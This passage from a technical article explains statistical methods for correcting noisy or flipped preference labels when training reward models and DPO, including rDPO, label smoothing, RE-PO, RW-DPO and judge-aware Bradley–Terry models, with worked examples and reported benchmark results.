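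An accurate $\eta_k$ limits the damage. At a margin of −4, a label from an annotator with $\eta_k = 0.98$ has a gradient of 0.46, nine times that of an annotator with $\eta_k = 0.8$. If a short test underrates an expert, the flip model suppresses the labels the company most needs from that expert. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) trains with ordinary DPO first and only then discounts labels that the model contradicts, much as RIME starts with a lenient threshold. This does not remove a bias that the model learned in the first stage.

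### Recovering the true margin

Take a pair for which an annotator would truly prefer response A 90% of the time, a margin of 2.20. With $\eta_k = 0.8$, the annotator reports a preference for A in 74% of comparisons:

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

The plain loss fits the 74% directly and gives a margin of $\ln(0.74/0.26)$, or 1.05. A constant loss weight, as before, changes nothing. The flip model works backwards from the recorded share to the true preference:

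$$\sigma(\Delta) = \frac{0.74 - (1-\eta_k)}{2\eta_k - 1} = \frac{0.74-0.20}{0.60} = 0.90$$

This restores the margin of 2.20. A scale model with $\beta_k = 0.476$ would also give 2.20 for this pair, but it would give wrong margins for other pairs.

| True preference for A | True margin | Recorded choices of A | Plain or weighted fit | Scale model, $\beta_k = 0.476$ | Flip model, $\eta_k = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
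| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 | 2.83 | 4.60 |

The plain fit ranks A first in every row, so the correction doesn't help here if the only question is which response is better. But the plain fit shrinks the gap between the margins of the second and third pairs from 2.40 to 0.30, so it hardly distinguishes a good response from an outstanding one. In DPO, the smaller margin also means a smaller change to the language model.

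The correction is sensitive to $\eta_k$, especially when the assumed value is too low. If the company assumes 0.85 instead of 0.80, the recovered margin is 1.68. If it assumes 0.75, the margin is 3.89, and at 0.74 or below no finite margin fits the data. A company that is unsure of an annotator's $\eta_k$ should err on the high side when recovering margins, because an overestimate leaves part of the shrinkage uncorrected but an underestimate can inflate the margins without limit.

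Random error also grows. In 100 independent comparisons of this pair, the recorded share has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, so a recorded share above 80%, the most the model allows, would not be surprising. Dividing by 0.6 raises the standard error of the estimated true preference to 7.3 points. A reward model reduces the problem by sharing information between similar comparisons.

### Label smoothing and the rDPO correction

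Two well-known changes to the loss start from the same assumption about flips. Write $\varepsilon = 1-\eta$ for the flip rate and $\ell(\Delta) = -\log\sigma(\Delta)$ for the plain loss. Label smoothing mixes in some of the loss for the opposite label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)$$

Label smoothing applied to DPO is called conservative DPO, or cDPO, which Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed in 2023. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) relates it to the flip model. The flip model's loss is the negative logarithm of an average, $-\log[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(\Delta)+\varepsilon\sigma(-\Delta)]$, while label smoothing averages the negative logarithms. By Jensen's inequality, the smoothed loss is never below the flip loss.

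An upper bound on a loss can have its minimum at a different point from the loss itself, and here it does. In the recovery example, smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ gives a margin of 0.59, further from the true 2.20 than the margin from the plain loss. The recorded 74% already includes the annotator's flips, and smoothing mixes in another 20%, which lowers the fitted share to 64.4%. Label smoothing does not undo flips, but it does limit overconfidence. Once a single label's margin passes 1.39, its gradient changes sign and pushes the margin back down, which can help a model that would otherwise memorize individual labels.

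To undo them, Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the opposite loss and rescale the result. They call the method robust DPO, or rDPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The loss is unbiased, meaning that its average over random flips equals the plain loss on the unflipped label. If $\Delta$ is the margin of the truly preferred response, the label is correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and reversed with probability $\varepsilon$. The average is then:

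$$\frac{\left[(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2\right]\ell(\Delta) + \left[\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)-\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\right]\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(\Delta)$$

The second bracket is zero, and the first equals $1-2\varepsilon$, which cancels the denominator. The flip likelihood and rDPO thus reach the same answer in the recovery example, where the true margin is 2.20, but they treat contradicted labels in opposite ways:

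| Loss | Gradient at a margin of −4 | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.98 | 1.05 |
| Constant weight of 0.5 | 0.49 | 1.05 |
| Label smoothing, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Flip likelihood, $\eta = 0.8$ | 0.05 | 2.20 |
| rDPO, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 1.32 | 2.20 |

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that smoothing subtracts $\varepsilon$ from the plain gradient, while rDPO adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. rDPO therefore gives every label, correct or flipped, a larger effect on the gradient. Because correct labels outnumber flipped ones, their added effect cancels the bias on average. rDPO does not depend on the current model to identify flipped labels, but each flipped label does more harm.

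That makes rDPO risky when every comparison has one label. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the gradient never falls below 0.33, however large the margin. A model flexible enough to fit each label separately can therefore reduce the loss indefinitely by widening the margins. The guarantees for rDPO rule this out by assuming bounded parameters, but a developer has to rely on limits such as a short training run.

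Noise also increases the data needed. According to the theory, rDPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons as DPO on clean labels. This is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, and 25 times at 40%.

The original rDPO method uses a single flip rate for the whole dataset. A company with an ARM for each annotator could substitute $\varepsilon_k = 1-\eta_k$, but the least reliable annotators would then have the largest gradients. At a margin of 0, the gradient is 2.5 for an annotator with a 40% flip rate and 0.63 for one with a 10% flip rate. Multiplying each annotator's rDPO loss by $(1-2\varepsilon_k)^2$ corrects this by reducing these gradients to 0.1 and 0.4, the same as under the flip likelihood.

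The two corrections are easy to confuse because Hugging Face's TRL, a common training library, controls both with one setting, `label_smoothing`. According to the *TRL documentation*, the setting produces cDPO unless the developer also selects the "robust" loss, which produces rDPO. In the current manual page, *DPO Trainer*, the value for the robust loss is defined as the probability that a label is flipped and must be below 0.5.

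### Tests with artificial flips

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on a task with a known reward. They trained GPT-2 Large, a small language model, to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. When 40% of the labels in the 10,000 training comparisons were flipped, DPO reached an average reward of 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and rDPO 0.99. DPO trained on clean labels also reached 0.99.

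Training a separate reward model and then using reinforcement learning gave different results. The plain loss scored 0.78, label smoothing 0.87 and the unbiased correction 0.94. Smoothing hurt DPO but helped the reward model. One possible reason is that a shrunken reward can still rank responses correctly, which may be enough for later reinforcement learning, whereas in DPO the margin directly determines how far the language model moves.

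The true flip rate in Anthropic-HH was unknown, so the researchers tried four values and found that 0.1 worked best for rDPO. With Llama-2-7B, rDPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for cDPO. The comparison somewhat favors rDPO because the researchers tuned the flip rate for rDPO and reused it for cDPO.

In a newer test, Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 comparisons with randomly flipped labels. They repeated each run with three random seeds and gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. They then used a reward model to compare the trained models' responses with those of a model trained with DPO on clean labels. The table shows win rates in percent, where 50 means equally good.

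| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9 | 43.9 | 49.4 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 36.6 | 46.6 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 29.9 | 40.0 |

Smoothing did worse than no correction at every flip rate, which is consistent with the recovery arithmetic. The unbiased correction recovered most of the loss at a 10% flip rate but only about a third at 30%.

These runs did not include the exact flip likelihood, but simulations in the same paper did. The true reward was a weighted sum of features, and each method's error was the distance between its estimated weights and the true weights, relative to the size of the true weights. With 10% to 40% of labels flipped at random, the average error was 0.63 for DPO, 0.41 for rDPO and 0.39 for the flip likelihood, compared with 0.16 for clean labels.

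Most of that improvement was in the size of the margins. The angle between the estimated and true weights, which determines how the model ranks responses, was 0.383 for both DPO and rDPO and 0.374 for the flip likelihood. Random flips shrink margins without favoring either response, so correcting for them removes little ranking error.

The flip likelihood did better when the flips fell only on clear-cut comparisons, those with a true margin of at least 3.5 in either direction. The angle error was 0.150 for DPO, 0.147 for rDPO and 0.093 for the flip likelihood, close to the 0.078 from clean labels. The fading gradient should help most with such flips because they strongly contradict a good model.

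On clean labels, correcting for flips raised the error from 0.16 with DPO to 0.31 with the flip likelihood and 0.45 with rDPO. A company should therefore have evidence of flips, such as failures on obvious gold questions, before it adopts either correction. As in the tests of RIME, random flips also make both corrections look better than they are.

### Why only ratios of scale parameters matter

Doubling every scale parameter and halving every reward leaves each product $\beta_k\Delta$ unchanged, so the predicted choices stay the same. For two annotators, scale parameters of 1 and 0.5 therefore fit the data exactly as well as 2 and 1 with rewards half as large. The data can show that one annotator's scale parameter is twice the other's, but not the absolute value of either. With a single annotator there is no ratio to estimate, so the parameter carries no information.

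Xu, Tan and colleagues prove that the only other freedom is to add the same constant to every reward, provided the items are not all equally good. To get unique values, they require the scale parameters to multiply to 1 and the rewards to add up to 0. They also require every scale parameter to be positive, because otherwise reversing the signs of all the parameters and rewards would fit equally well but rank the worst item first.

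The common factor still matters for training a language model. In DPO, each scale parameter multiplies the constant $\beta$, so doubling them all halves the change in log-probabilities needed to explain the same choices. With a separate reward model, the factor changes the size of the rewards relative to any penalty for moving away from the original language model. Making the scale parameters multiply to 1 across annotators fixes the common factor, so the developer's other settings keep their meaning when the estimates change.

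The flip model doesn't have this scale ambiguity, but it has the same mirror-image ambiguity as agreement rates, because replacing every $\eta_k$ with $1-\eta_k$ and reversing every margin leaves the predictions unchanged. This matters when training has to estimate $\eta_k$ along with the reward. Luo and colleagues' initial DPO fit also selects the solution in which most labels are right.

### Scale parameters for AI judges

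The most direct recent evidence for scale parameters comes from panels of AI judges. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, propose BT-σ, which gives each item a score $s_i$ and each judge a parameter $\sigma_k$:

$$P_k(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \sigma\left(\frac{s_i-s_j}{\sigma_k}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is a number, not the sigmoid function $\sigma(\cdot)$, and $1/\sigma_k$ is the scale parameter $\beta_k$. The method estimates all the scores and parameters together, without human labels.

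The researchers used eight small models of about 3 to 9 billion parameters as judges on two datasets. SummEval has 100 news articles with 16 summaries each, and Topical-Chat has 60 conversations with six possible replies each. The judges compared every pair of summaries or replies in both orders on four qualities, such as coherence and fluency, and gave probabilities instead of simple choices. The researchers averaged the probabilities from the two orders to reduce position bias, then correlated each method's rankings with human scores on a scale where 100 means identical order.

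| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all judges equal | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| BT-σ | 50.5 | 59.8 |
| BT-σ with choices instead of probabilities | 48.3 | 60.2 |

The gains of 1.1 and 1.3 points are modest. BT-σ improved the coherence rankings for summaries by 3.4 points but did slightly worse on two of the eight qualities. On SummEval, its average was almost the same as the 50.4 scored by the best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, so anyone who already knew which judge was best would have gained almost nothing from using the panel.

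The scale parameters help identify good judges when there are no human labels. On SummEval, $1/\sigma_k$ had a correlation of 0.72 with how well each judge's rankings matched human scores, although with eight judges the 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.95. The correlation with consistency was stronger, at 0.90. Qian and colleagues measured consistency by how rarely a judge's preferences formed a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A). The scale parameter therefore follows self-consistency more closely than accuracy. A judge that always prefers longer responses would never produce a cycle, so it would count as consistent even if its rankings matched human scores poorly.

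Xu, Tan and colleagues use the same model to rank language models, with $\gamma_k$ in place of $1/\sigma_k$. They also add confidence intervals, and ignoring the differences between judges harms these most. In simulations with 10 to 100 language models and 5 to 20 judges, they generated 500 datasets for each setting and calculated 95% intervals for the language models' scores. The intervals from the judge-aware model contained the true score about 95% of the time. Those from the standard Bradley–Terry model did so less often, and their coverage got worse as the number of comparisons grew.

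More data reduces the standard model's random error but not its bias, so its intervals narrow around the wrong values. If an estimated score is off by 0.2 and its interval extends 0.4 in each direction, the interval still contains the true score. With sixteen times as many comparisons, the interval extends only 0.1 in each direction and no longer contains the true score.

In these simulations, the bias affects the gaps between scores more than the order. Every judge was equally likely to see every pair. With this balanced design, the standard model ranks items by number of wins. Better items win more often on average whatever the scale parameters are, so the order is correct given enough data.

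The standard model can rank items in the wrong order when judges compare different pairs. Suppose the true margin of A over C is 1 and that of B over C is 1.5, so B is best. A sharp judge with a scale parameter of 2 compares only A with C, and chooses A 88% of the time. A less sharp judge with a parameter of 0.5 compares only B with C, and chooses B 68% of the time. The standard model then estimates margins of 2 for A and 0.75 for B, which wrongly puts A first, and more such comparisons only narrow the uncertainty around these estimates. The judge-aware model can correct the order only if the judges also share some comparisons. The same error can arise in reward learning, where annotators often label different prompts.

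Xu, Tan and colleagues had ten AI judges evaluate responses from 20 older models in real data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. The judge-aware ranking correlated at 0.9955 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.9699 for the standard model's ranking. The judge-aware ranking also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, but GPT-4 scored only 0.003 above the runner-up, Claude-v1, and the interval around each score was about 0.43 wide, so the data could not separate the two.

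The paper also cites narrower intervals as evidence that the judge-aware model is more precise. Its intervals average 0.264 wide, compared with 0.278 for the standard model. However, the unit of reward is arbitrary, so widths from the two models are not directly comparable. The judge-aware scores span a smaller range, 1.31 instead of 1.93, and relative to that range the judge-aware intervals are wider, at 20% instead of 14%.

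Both methods rank a fixed set of items, each with its own score and many comparisons. Neither trains a reward model, which has to score responses that no judge has seen and often learns from a single comparison of each pair. The results support using scale parameters to combine AI judges' verdicts, but they don't show that the same parameters improve a trained reward model.

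## Learning reliability and the reward at the same time

Loss weights and choice models both need a reliability score for each annotator. Joint estimation learns these scores while the reward model trains. It scores annotators partly by how well their labels agree with the model's predictions, and it gives labels from more reliable annotators more influence on the model. Annotators don't need to label the same comparisons, so the method works on datasets with one label per comparison. However, if the model learns a common mistake, annotators who don't make that mistake can receive low reliability scores.

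### Crowd-BT

Many later methods are based on Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013. It ranks a fixed set of items by giving each item a score and each annotator a reliability $\eta_k$, and it connects the two through the flip model. It alternates between adjusting the scores and adjusting the reliabilities.

The scores make it possible to assess annotators who never saw the same pair. Suppose many people prefer A to B, and many others prefer B to C. The fitted scores then put A well above C. If an annotator picks C over A, their estimated reliability falls, even if nobody else judged that pair.

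According to *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Crowd-BT needs gold questions to set the starting reliabilities and was introduced without a guarantee about the solution its alternating updates reach. Because Crowd-BT learns a separate score for each item, it also can't score a response that nobody has compared. A reward model can score new responses, so learning it jointly with reliability makes it possible to assess an annotator on prompts that no one else has labeled.

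### How RE-PO works

*RE-PO* replaces Crowd-BT's item scores with the predictions of the language model in training. Before training, the developer gives every annotator the same starting reliability, such as 0.9. The method then repeats four steps for each batch of comparisons:

1. **Predict.** Calculate the probability that the reported preference is the true one, ignoring who reported it. With DPO, this is $p_i = \sigma(\Delta_i)$.

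2. **Judge the label.** Use Bayes' rule to combine that prediction with the annotator's reliability. This is the E-step of EM, and the result $c_i$ is the probability that the label is correct.

$$c_i = \frac{\eta_k\,p_i}{\eta_k\,p_i + (1-\eta_k)(1-p_i)}$$

3. **Update the model.** Train on the reported preference with weight $c_i$ and on its opposite with weight $1-c_i$, treating $c_i$ as a constant.

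$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \left[c_i\log p_i + (1-c_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]$$

4. **Update the annotators.** Move each annotator's reliability part of the way toward $\bar c_k$, the average $c_i$ of that person's labels in the batch. The constant $\alpha$ sets how far.

$$\eta_k \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\eta_k + \alpha\,\bar c_k$$

Suppose the model gives a reported preference a 20% chance of being the true one before taking the annotator's label into account. If the annotator's reliability is 0.9, the label is correct with probability $0.18/(0.18+0.08) = 0.69$. If the reliability is 0.6, the probability is $0.12/(0.12+0.32) = 0.27$. The reported preference therefore becomes more likely than not only with the more reliable annotator.

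The pull on the margin is $c_i - p_i$, which is 0.49 for the first annotator and 0.07 for the second, compared with 0.80 under the plain loss. The flip likelihood gives the same gradients when $\eta_k$ is known, so RE-PO's contribution is to estimate $\eta_k$ during training. While $\eta_k$ is above one half, $c_i$ is always larger than $p_i$, so the pull toward the reported preference can weaken but not reverse, although the paper describes a low $c_i$ as reversing the training direction.

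The following example shows how an annotator loses reliability. The annotator starts at 0.9 and gives five labels:

| Model's probability for the reported preference | Probability that the label is correct |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 |

The average is 0.81. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a single batch lowers the reliability estimate only from 0.90 to 0.89. A full update ($\alpha = 1$) would lower it to 0.81, and a second full update would lower it to 0.71. If the model's predictions never changed, the estimate would keep falling toward 0.5, because the predictions contradict this person's labels as often and as strongly as they support them.

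The starting reliability should also be above 0.5 and below 1. At exactly 1, every label counts as correct and the reliability can never fall, so RE-PO becomes ordinary training. At exactly 0.5, $c_i$ equals $p_i$ and the model learns nothing. Below 0.5, the method starts by assuming that most labels are backwards.

RE-PO extends to other losses by defining $p_i$ as $\sigma(\ell_i^- - \ell_i^+)$, where $\ell_i^+$ is the loss for the reported preference and $\ell_i^-$ is the loss for its opposite. For DPO, this recovers the Bradley–Terry model exactly. For a loss that doesn't come from a probability model, such as IPO's squared error, this definition can change what the original method optimizes.

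### RE-PO's results without annotator identities

The datasets in the main experiments, built from a collection of prompts called UltraFeedback, don't record who gave each label. RE-PO therefore treated all the labels as the work of one virtual annotator and learned a single reliability for the whole dataset, rather than one for each person. Labels differed in credibility only because some matched the model's predictions better than others.

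The paper's defense of this is that two annotators can be represented by their average reliability. The average gives the correct overall error rate but hides the difference between the annotators. Suppose half the labels come from an annotator with reliability 0.9 and half from one with reliability 0.6, so the average is 0.75. If the model gives a label a 20% chance, using the average makes the probability that the label is correct 0.43, whoever gave it. Using each annotator's own reliability makes it 0.69 for the first and 0.27 for the second.

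The researchers trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with DPO, IPO, SimPO and CPO, which adds a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates in percent, corrected for response length.

| Model and method | Standard | Label smoothing | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, DPO | 28.5 | 29.7 | 35.5 |
| Mistral, IPO | 30.8 | 29.7 | 32.9 |
| Mistral, SimPO | 28.3 | 26.5 | 30.4 |
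| Mistral, CPO | 26.3 | 28.5 | 27.6 |
| Llama, DPO | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| Llama, IPO | 43.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| Llama, SimPO | 44.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama, CPO | 35.9 | 35.3 | 40.1 |

RE-PO beat the standard method in all eight cases, with a median gain of about 2.9 points. (The paper's text wrongly gives the baseline for Llama with IPO as 48.6. Its table gives 43.6, which matches the stated gain of 4.7 points.) Label smoothing did better than RE-PO for Mistral with CPO and for Llama with SimPO, although RE-PO had a higher win rate without length correction for Llama with SimPO, at 39.4 against 38.7. RE-PO also beat rDPO, which scored 28.1 with Mistral and 37.3 with Llama, both below plain DPO.

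The largest gain, 7.0 points for Mistral with DPO, depended on the settings. The researchers varied the starting reliability and the update speed one at a time:

| Version (Mistral, DPO) | Length-corrected win rate | Uncorrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 28.5 | 28.6 |
| RE-PO, $\eta = 0.9$ at the start, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 35.5 | 33.0 |
| $\eta = 0.99$ at the start | 30.9 | 31.7 |
| $\eta = 0.75$ at the start | 31.1 | 33.3 |
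| $\eta = 0.55$ at the start | 31.4 | 32.0 |
| $\alpha = 0.001$ | 30.9 | 27.8 |
| $\alpha = 0.01$ | 30.1 | 27.2 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 31.1 | 28.9 |

The other seven settings gained between 1.6 and 4.9 points after length correction, but before correction two of them did worse than plain DPO. The researchers appear to have chosen the settings on the same benchmark they used to measure the gain, so the 7.0 figure is probably optimistic. A company that adopts RE-PO with untuned settings should expect a gain closer to 2.6 points, the median of the other seven.

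The extra computation is modest. Training took about 11% longer on average, although SimPO took 32–40% longer.

RE-PO can also identify labels worth rechecking. In one comparison, the prompt asked only for a number from 1 to 14 classifying a text. Both responses gave the right number. The rejected one added a short explanation, while the chosen one continued with a long series of unrelated problems and answers, some of them wrong. RE-PO estimated a probability of 0.037 that this label was correct.

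### RE-PO with 227 real annotators

RE-PO estimated a separate reliability for each annotator only in the test on MultiPref, which had 227 annotators. In that test, Llama's length-corrected win rate was 41.1% with RE-PO and 36.7% with DPO, and Mistral's was 31.8% and 28.8%. The gains were similar, at 4.1 and 2.7 points, when a different AI judge scored the responses.

The benefit may not have come from knowing the annotators' identities. The paper doesn't compare this version with one that treats all 227 people as a single annotator, and the single-annotator runs on the other datasets gained about as much. A company could easily run that comparison on its own data by replacing every annotator's identifier with the same value.

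Most of the 227 estimated reliabilities were close to 1, with a tail of lower ones. Huang and colleagues' Dawid–Skene scores for the same dataset averaged 0.646. Some of this difference comes from how the two methods define reliability. RE-PO's $\eta_k$ is lowered only by errors beyond those the Bradley–Terry model predicts, so a person with $\eta_k = 1$ can still pick the worse of two similar responses. The Dawid–Skene scores also treated ties as a separate answer.

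Another possible reason is that a large language model can memorize individual labels, including wrong ones. As it does, $p_i$ approaches 1 for each reported preference, and so do $c_i$ and the annotator's estimated reliability. To avoid this, developers can score each annotator with a model trained on other people's labels.

The estimates also depended on the starting value. When the researchers raised the starting reliability from 0.80 to 0.99, the estimates for the main group of annotators moved closer to 1 and bunched more tightly. The tail of low estimates remained in every case, so the method seems better at identifying unusual annotators than at measuring their accuracy.

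*RE-PO* also proves that full updates converge to an annotator's true reliability, but only if the model already predicts true preferences with the right probabilities. In one test, the researchers treated GPT-4o's labels as correct and added known amounts of random noise. The estimated reliabilities closely tracked the true ones, both with one annotator and with two. This supports the method for random errors, which a reward model can't learn as a pattern.

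### A separate reliability for every comparison

Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, assigns a reliability $\eta_i$ to each comparison instead of each annotator, so it can correct a careful annotator's occasional mistake. When $\eta_i = 1$, the comparison trains as in DPO. When $\eta_i = 0.5$, it has no effect, and when $\eta_i = 0$, the model trains on the opposite preference.

If each label has its own reliability $\eta_i$ with no restriction, the best fit sets $\eta_i = 1$ wherever the model agrees with the label and $\eta_i = 0$ wherever it disagrees. The labels could then never correct the model, so RW-DPO adds a penalty for lowering $\eta_i$.

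RW-DPO first trains with ordinary DPO. It then divides each margin by a robust measure of how widely all the margins vary, which gives a standardized margin $z_i$. Without this step, margins would grow during training and the method would distrust more and more labels. If $z_i$ is zero or positive, $\eta_i$ is 1. If it is negative, the new value is:

$$\eta_i^{\text{new}} = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{t_i(1-m_i)}{2|m_i|(1+t_i)}\right\}, \qquad m_i = \tanh\frac{z_i}{2}, \qquad t_i = \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \frac{\ln\eta_i}{a}\right)$$

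Here $t_i$ measures how strongly the penalty counteracts a further reduction in $\eta_i$. It shrinks as $\eta_i$ falls, so $\eta_i$ can reach zero for a strongly contradicted label. The method then trains the language model with the new values and repeats the process.

The constants $\lambda$ and $a$ come from two settings, the cut and the saturation weight. The cut is how far below zero $z_i$ must be before the method starts to distrust a label, and the saturation weight is the value of $\eta_i$ below which the label is reversed. The table shows where $\eta_i$ settles if the update repeats while the model stays fixed. The method uses the cautious settings (a cut of 0.85 and a saturation weight of 0.005) for the language model. The other settings (a cut of 1 and a saturation weight of 0.3) allow reversal.

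| Standardized margin | Cautious settings | Settings that allow reversal |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| −1.5 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| −2 | 0.64 | 0 |
| −4 | 0.55 | 0 |

With the cautious settings, the method never reverses a label, however strongly the model's prediction contradicts it. This is sensible for a language model, because its prediction is often wrong when it contradicts a label.

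### RW-DPO's results

In Luo and colleagues' simulations with random flips, RW-DPO's average error was 0.381, barely below the flip likelihood's 0.385. On clean labels, its error was 0.178, well below the flip likelihood's 0.311 and close to DPO's 0.162. RW-DPO is therefore less risky than the flip likelihood for a company that doesn't know whether its labels contain many flips.

RW-DPO also identified obvious flips with few false positives. When only the labels of clear-cut comparisons were flipped, it flagged 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO, a competing method that sorts comparisons into correct, flipped and tied, flagged 99% of the flipped labels but also 15% of the correct ones.

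Results on a language model were less precise. In the earlier test on a small Qwen model, the win rates against DPO trained on clean labels were:

| Labels flipped | DPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| 10% | 45.9 | 53.7 | 53.4 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 54.0 | 55.1 |

Both methods kept their win rates above 50% even with 30% of the labels flipped, well above rDPO's 40.0%. They performed about equally well, since differences of a point or two are within the variation between random seeds. Both also beat DPO when no flips were added, so part of their benefit comes from something other than handling the added flips. They may be correcting errors already in the dataset, or giving less weight in training to labels to which the model assigns low probability.

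RW-DPO achieved this while flagging only 30–31% of the flipped labels. It also flagged 11–13% of the unflipped ones. The precision of its flags rose from 0.17–0.42 after one pass through the data to 0.24–0.50 after two, so at most half of the flags were right. They are therefore useful for softening the loss or choosing labels to recheck, but too unreliable for automatically deleting labels or judging the people who gave them.

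### What one label can reveal

No method can reliably identify a flip from one label when the responses are close. Luo and colleagues prove this for the most favorable case, in which the true reward is known. If flipped and unflipped labels are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart is:

$$e = \frac{1}{1+e^{|\Delta|}}$$

The best rule is to call a label flipped whenever it favors the lower-scoring response. At a margin of 2, this rule is wrong 12% of the time, because an honest annotator picks the lower-scoring response that often and a flipped label favors the higher-scoring response equally often. The error rate is 50% at a margin of 0, 27% at 1 and 1.8% at 4.

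Flips are usually less common than correct labels, which makes a contradiction weaker evidence of a flip. Suppose 10% of labels are flipped. At a margin of 2, a label that contradicts the true reward has only a 45% chance of being flipped. The best guess is that every label at this margin is unflipped, so the rule finds no flips there. The margin must exceed $\ln 9$, about 2.2, before a contradicting label is more likely than not to be flipped.

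Finding every flip is harder still, and requires margins that grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $n$. Luo and colleagues prove that perfect recovery is possible when every margin is somewhat larger than $\ln n$, which is about 10 for a dataset of 20,000 comparisons. Many pairs in real datasets have much smaller margins.

The limit applies only to single labels. If an honest annotator and a random clicker each label 100 pairs with a margin of 2, the first will contradict the true reward about 12 times and the second about 50 times. The two are easy to tell apart, even though many of their individual errors are impossible to identify. This is a good reason to record who gave each label and to estimate each person's reliability when they label enough comparisons.

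### Ranking items with many annotators

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* uses the scale model instead of the flip model and estimates it with a fast form of EM called BoRaEM. If $d_i$ is the current difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected items, the annotator's new scale parameter is:

$$\beta_k = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i \kappa_i d_i^2}, \qquad \kappa_i = \frac{\tanh(\beta_k d_i/2)}{2\beta_k d_i}$$

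The sums run over annotator $k$'s comparisons, and $\kappa_i$ uses the previous value of $\beta_k$. Suppose $\beta_k$ starts at 1, and the annotator judges four pairs whose scores differ by 2 and picks the higher-scoring item in three. The first update gives 0.66, the second gives 0.57, and the estimate settles at 0.55, where the model predicts the observed 75% success rate. An annotator who usually picks the lower-scoring item gets a negative $\beta_k$, so the method can learn from people who invert their answers.

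BoRaEM's gains on existing datasets were small. In one dataset, 4,091 workers made 250,249 comparisons of which of two faces was older. BoRaEM put 79.21% of pairs in the right order, and the standard Bradley–Terry model 79.01%. The dataset's creators had already used gold questions to remove careless workers, so there was less left to correct. On 11,763 comparisons of how difficult texts were to read, the standard model scored 68.04%, BoRaEM 69.59% and the older Crowd-BT 70.02%.

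The benefit was larger when the researchers added fake workers who clicked at random, always picked the same side, or inverted their answers. As the fake workers' share rose to 44% of the total, the standard model's rankings got much worse, while BoRaEM and two similar methods were least affected. BoRaEM was also faster than Crowd-BT on the face data, taking 6.6 seconds instead of 138.

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, find a similar dependence on annotator quality. Their method, BBQ, assumes that each annotator judges a comparison with probability $q_k$ and otherwise guesses. It fits these probabilities by EM with a Beta prior. A $q_k$ of 0.8 corresponds to an $\eta_k$ of 0.9 in the flip model. Because $q_k$ can't be negative, BBQ can discount an annotator who inverts answers but can't learn from the inverted answers.

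Aczel and colleagues collected comparisons of compressed images from screened and unscreened annotators. They repeatedly resampled the data and counted how often each method chose the same best item as it had on the full dataset:

| Annotators | Bradley–Terry with a prior | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 98.9% | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| Unscreened | 24.3% | 33.2% | 61.9% |
| All | 75.1% | 85.3% | 99.3% |

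This measures stability, and a method can be stable but wrong. One check of correctness is the original image, which is in the dataset and should rank first. With unscreened annotators, only BBQ ranked it first. The three methods differed little over the whole ranking. With all annotators, the rank correlation between the resampled and full rankings was 0.924 for both older methods and 0.927 for BBQ.

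### When the estimates are unreliable

Dreher, Vouga and Fussell object in the title of a 2024 paper that estimated judge reliabilities are not reliable. Experiments with the newer methods help identify conditions in which this warning deserves attention.

The most common problem is too little data per person. Suppose an annotator's true $\eta_k$ is 0.9 and the true rewards are known. With 40 comparisons, the standard error of the estimated $\eta_k$ is about 0.08 if the margin is 2. If the margin is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.32, which makes the estimate nearly useless. Aczel and colleagues suspect this is why Crowd-BT did poorly on their full dataset, where each crowdworker had made fewer than 40 comparisons.

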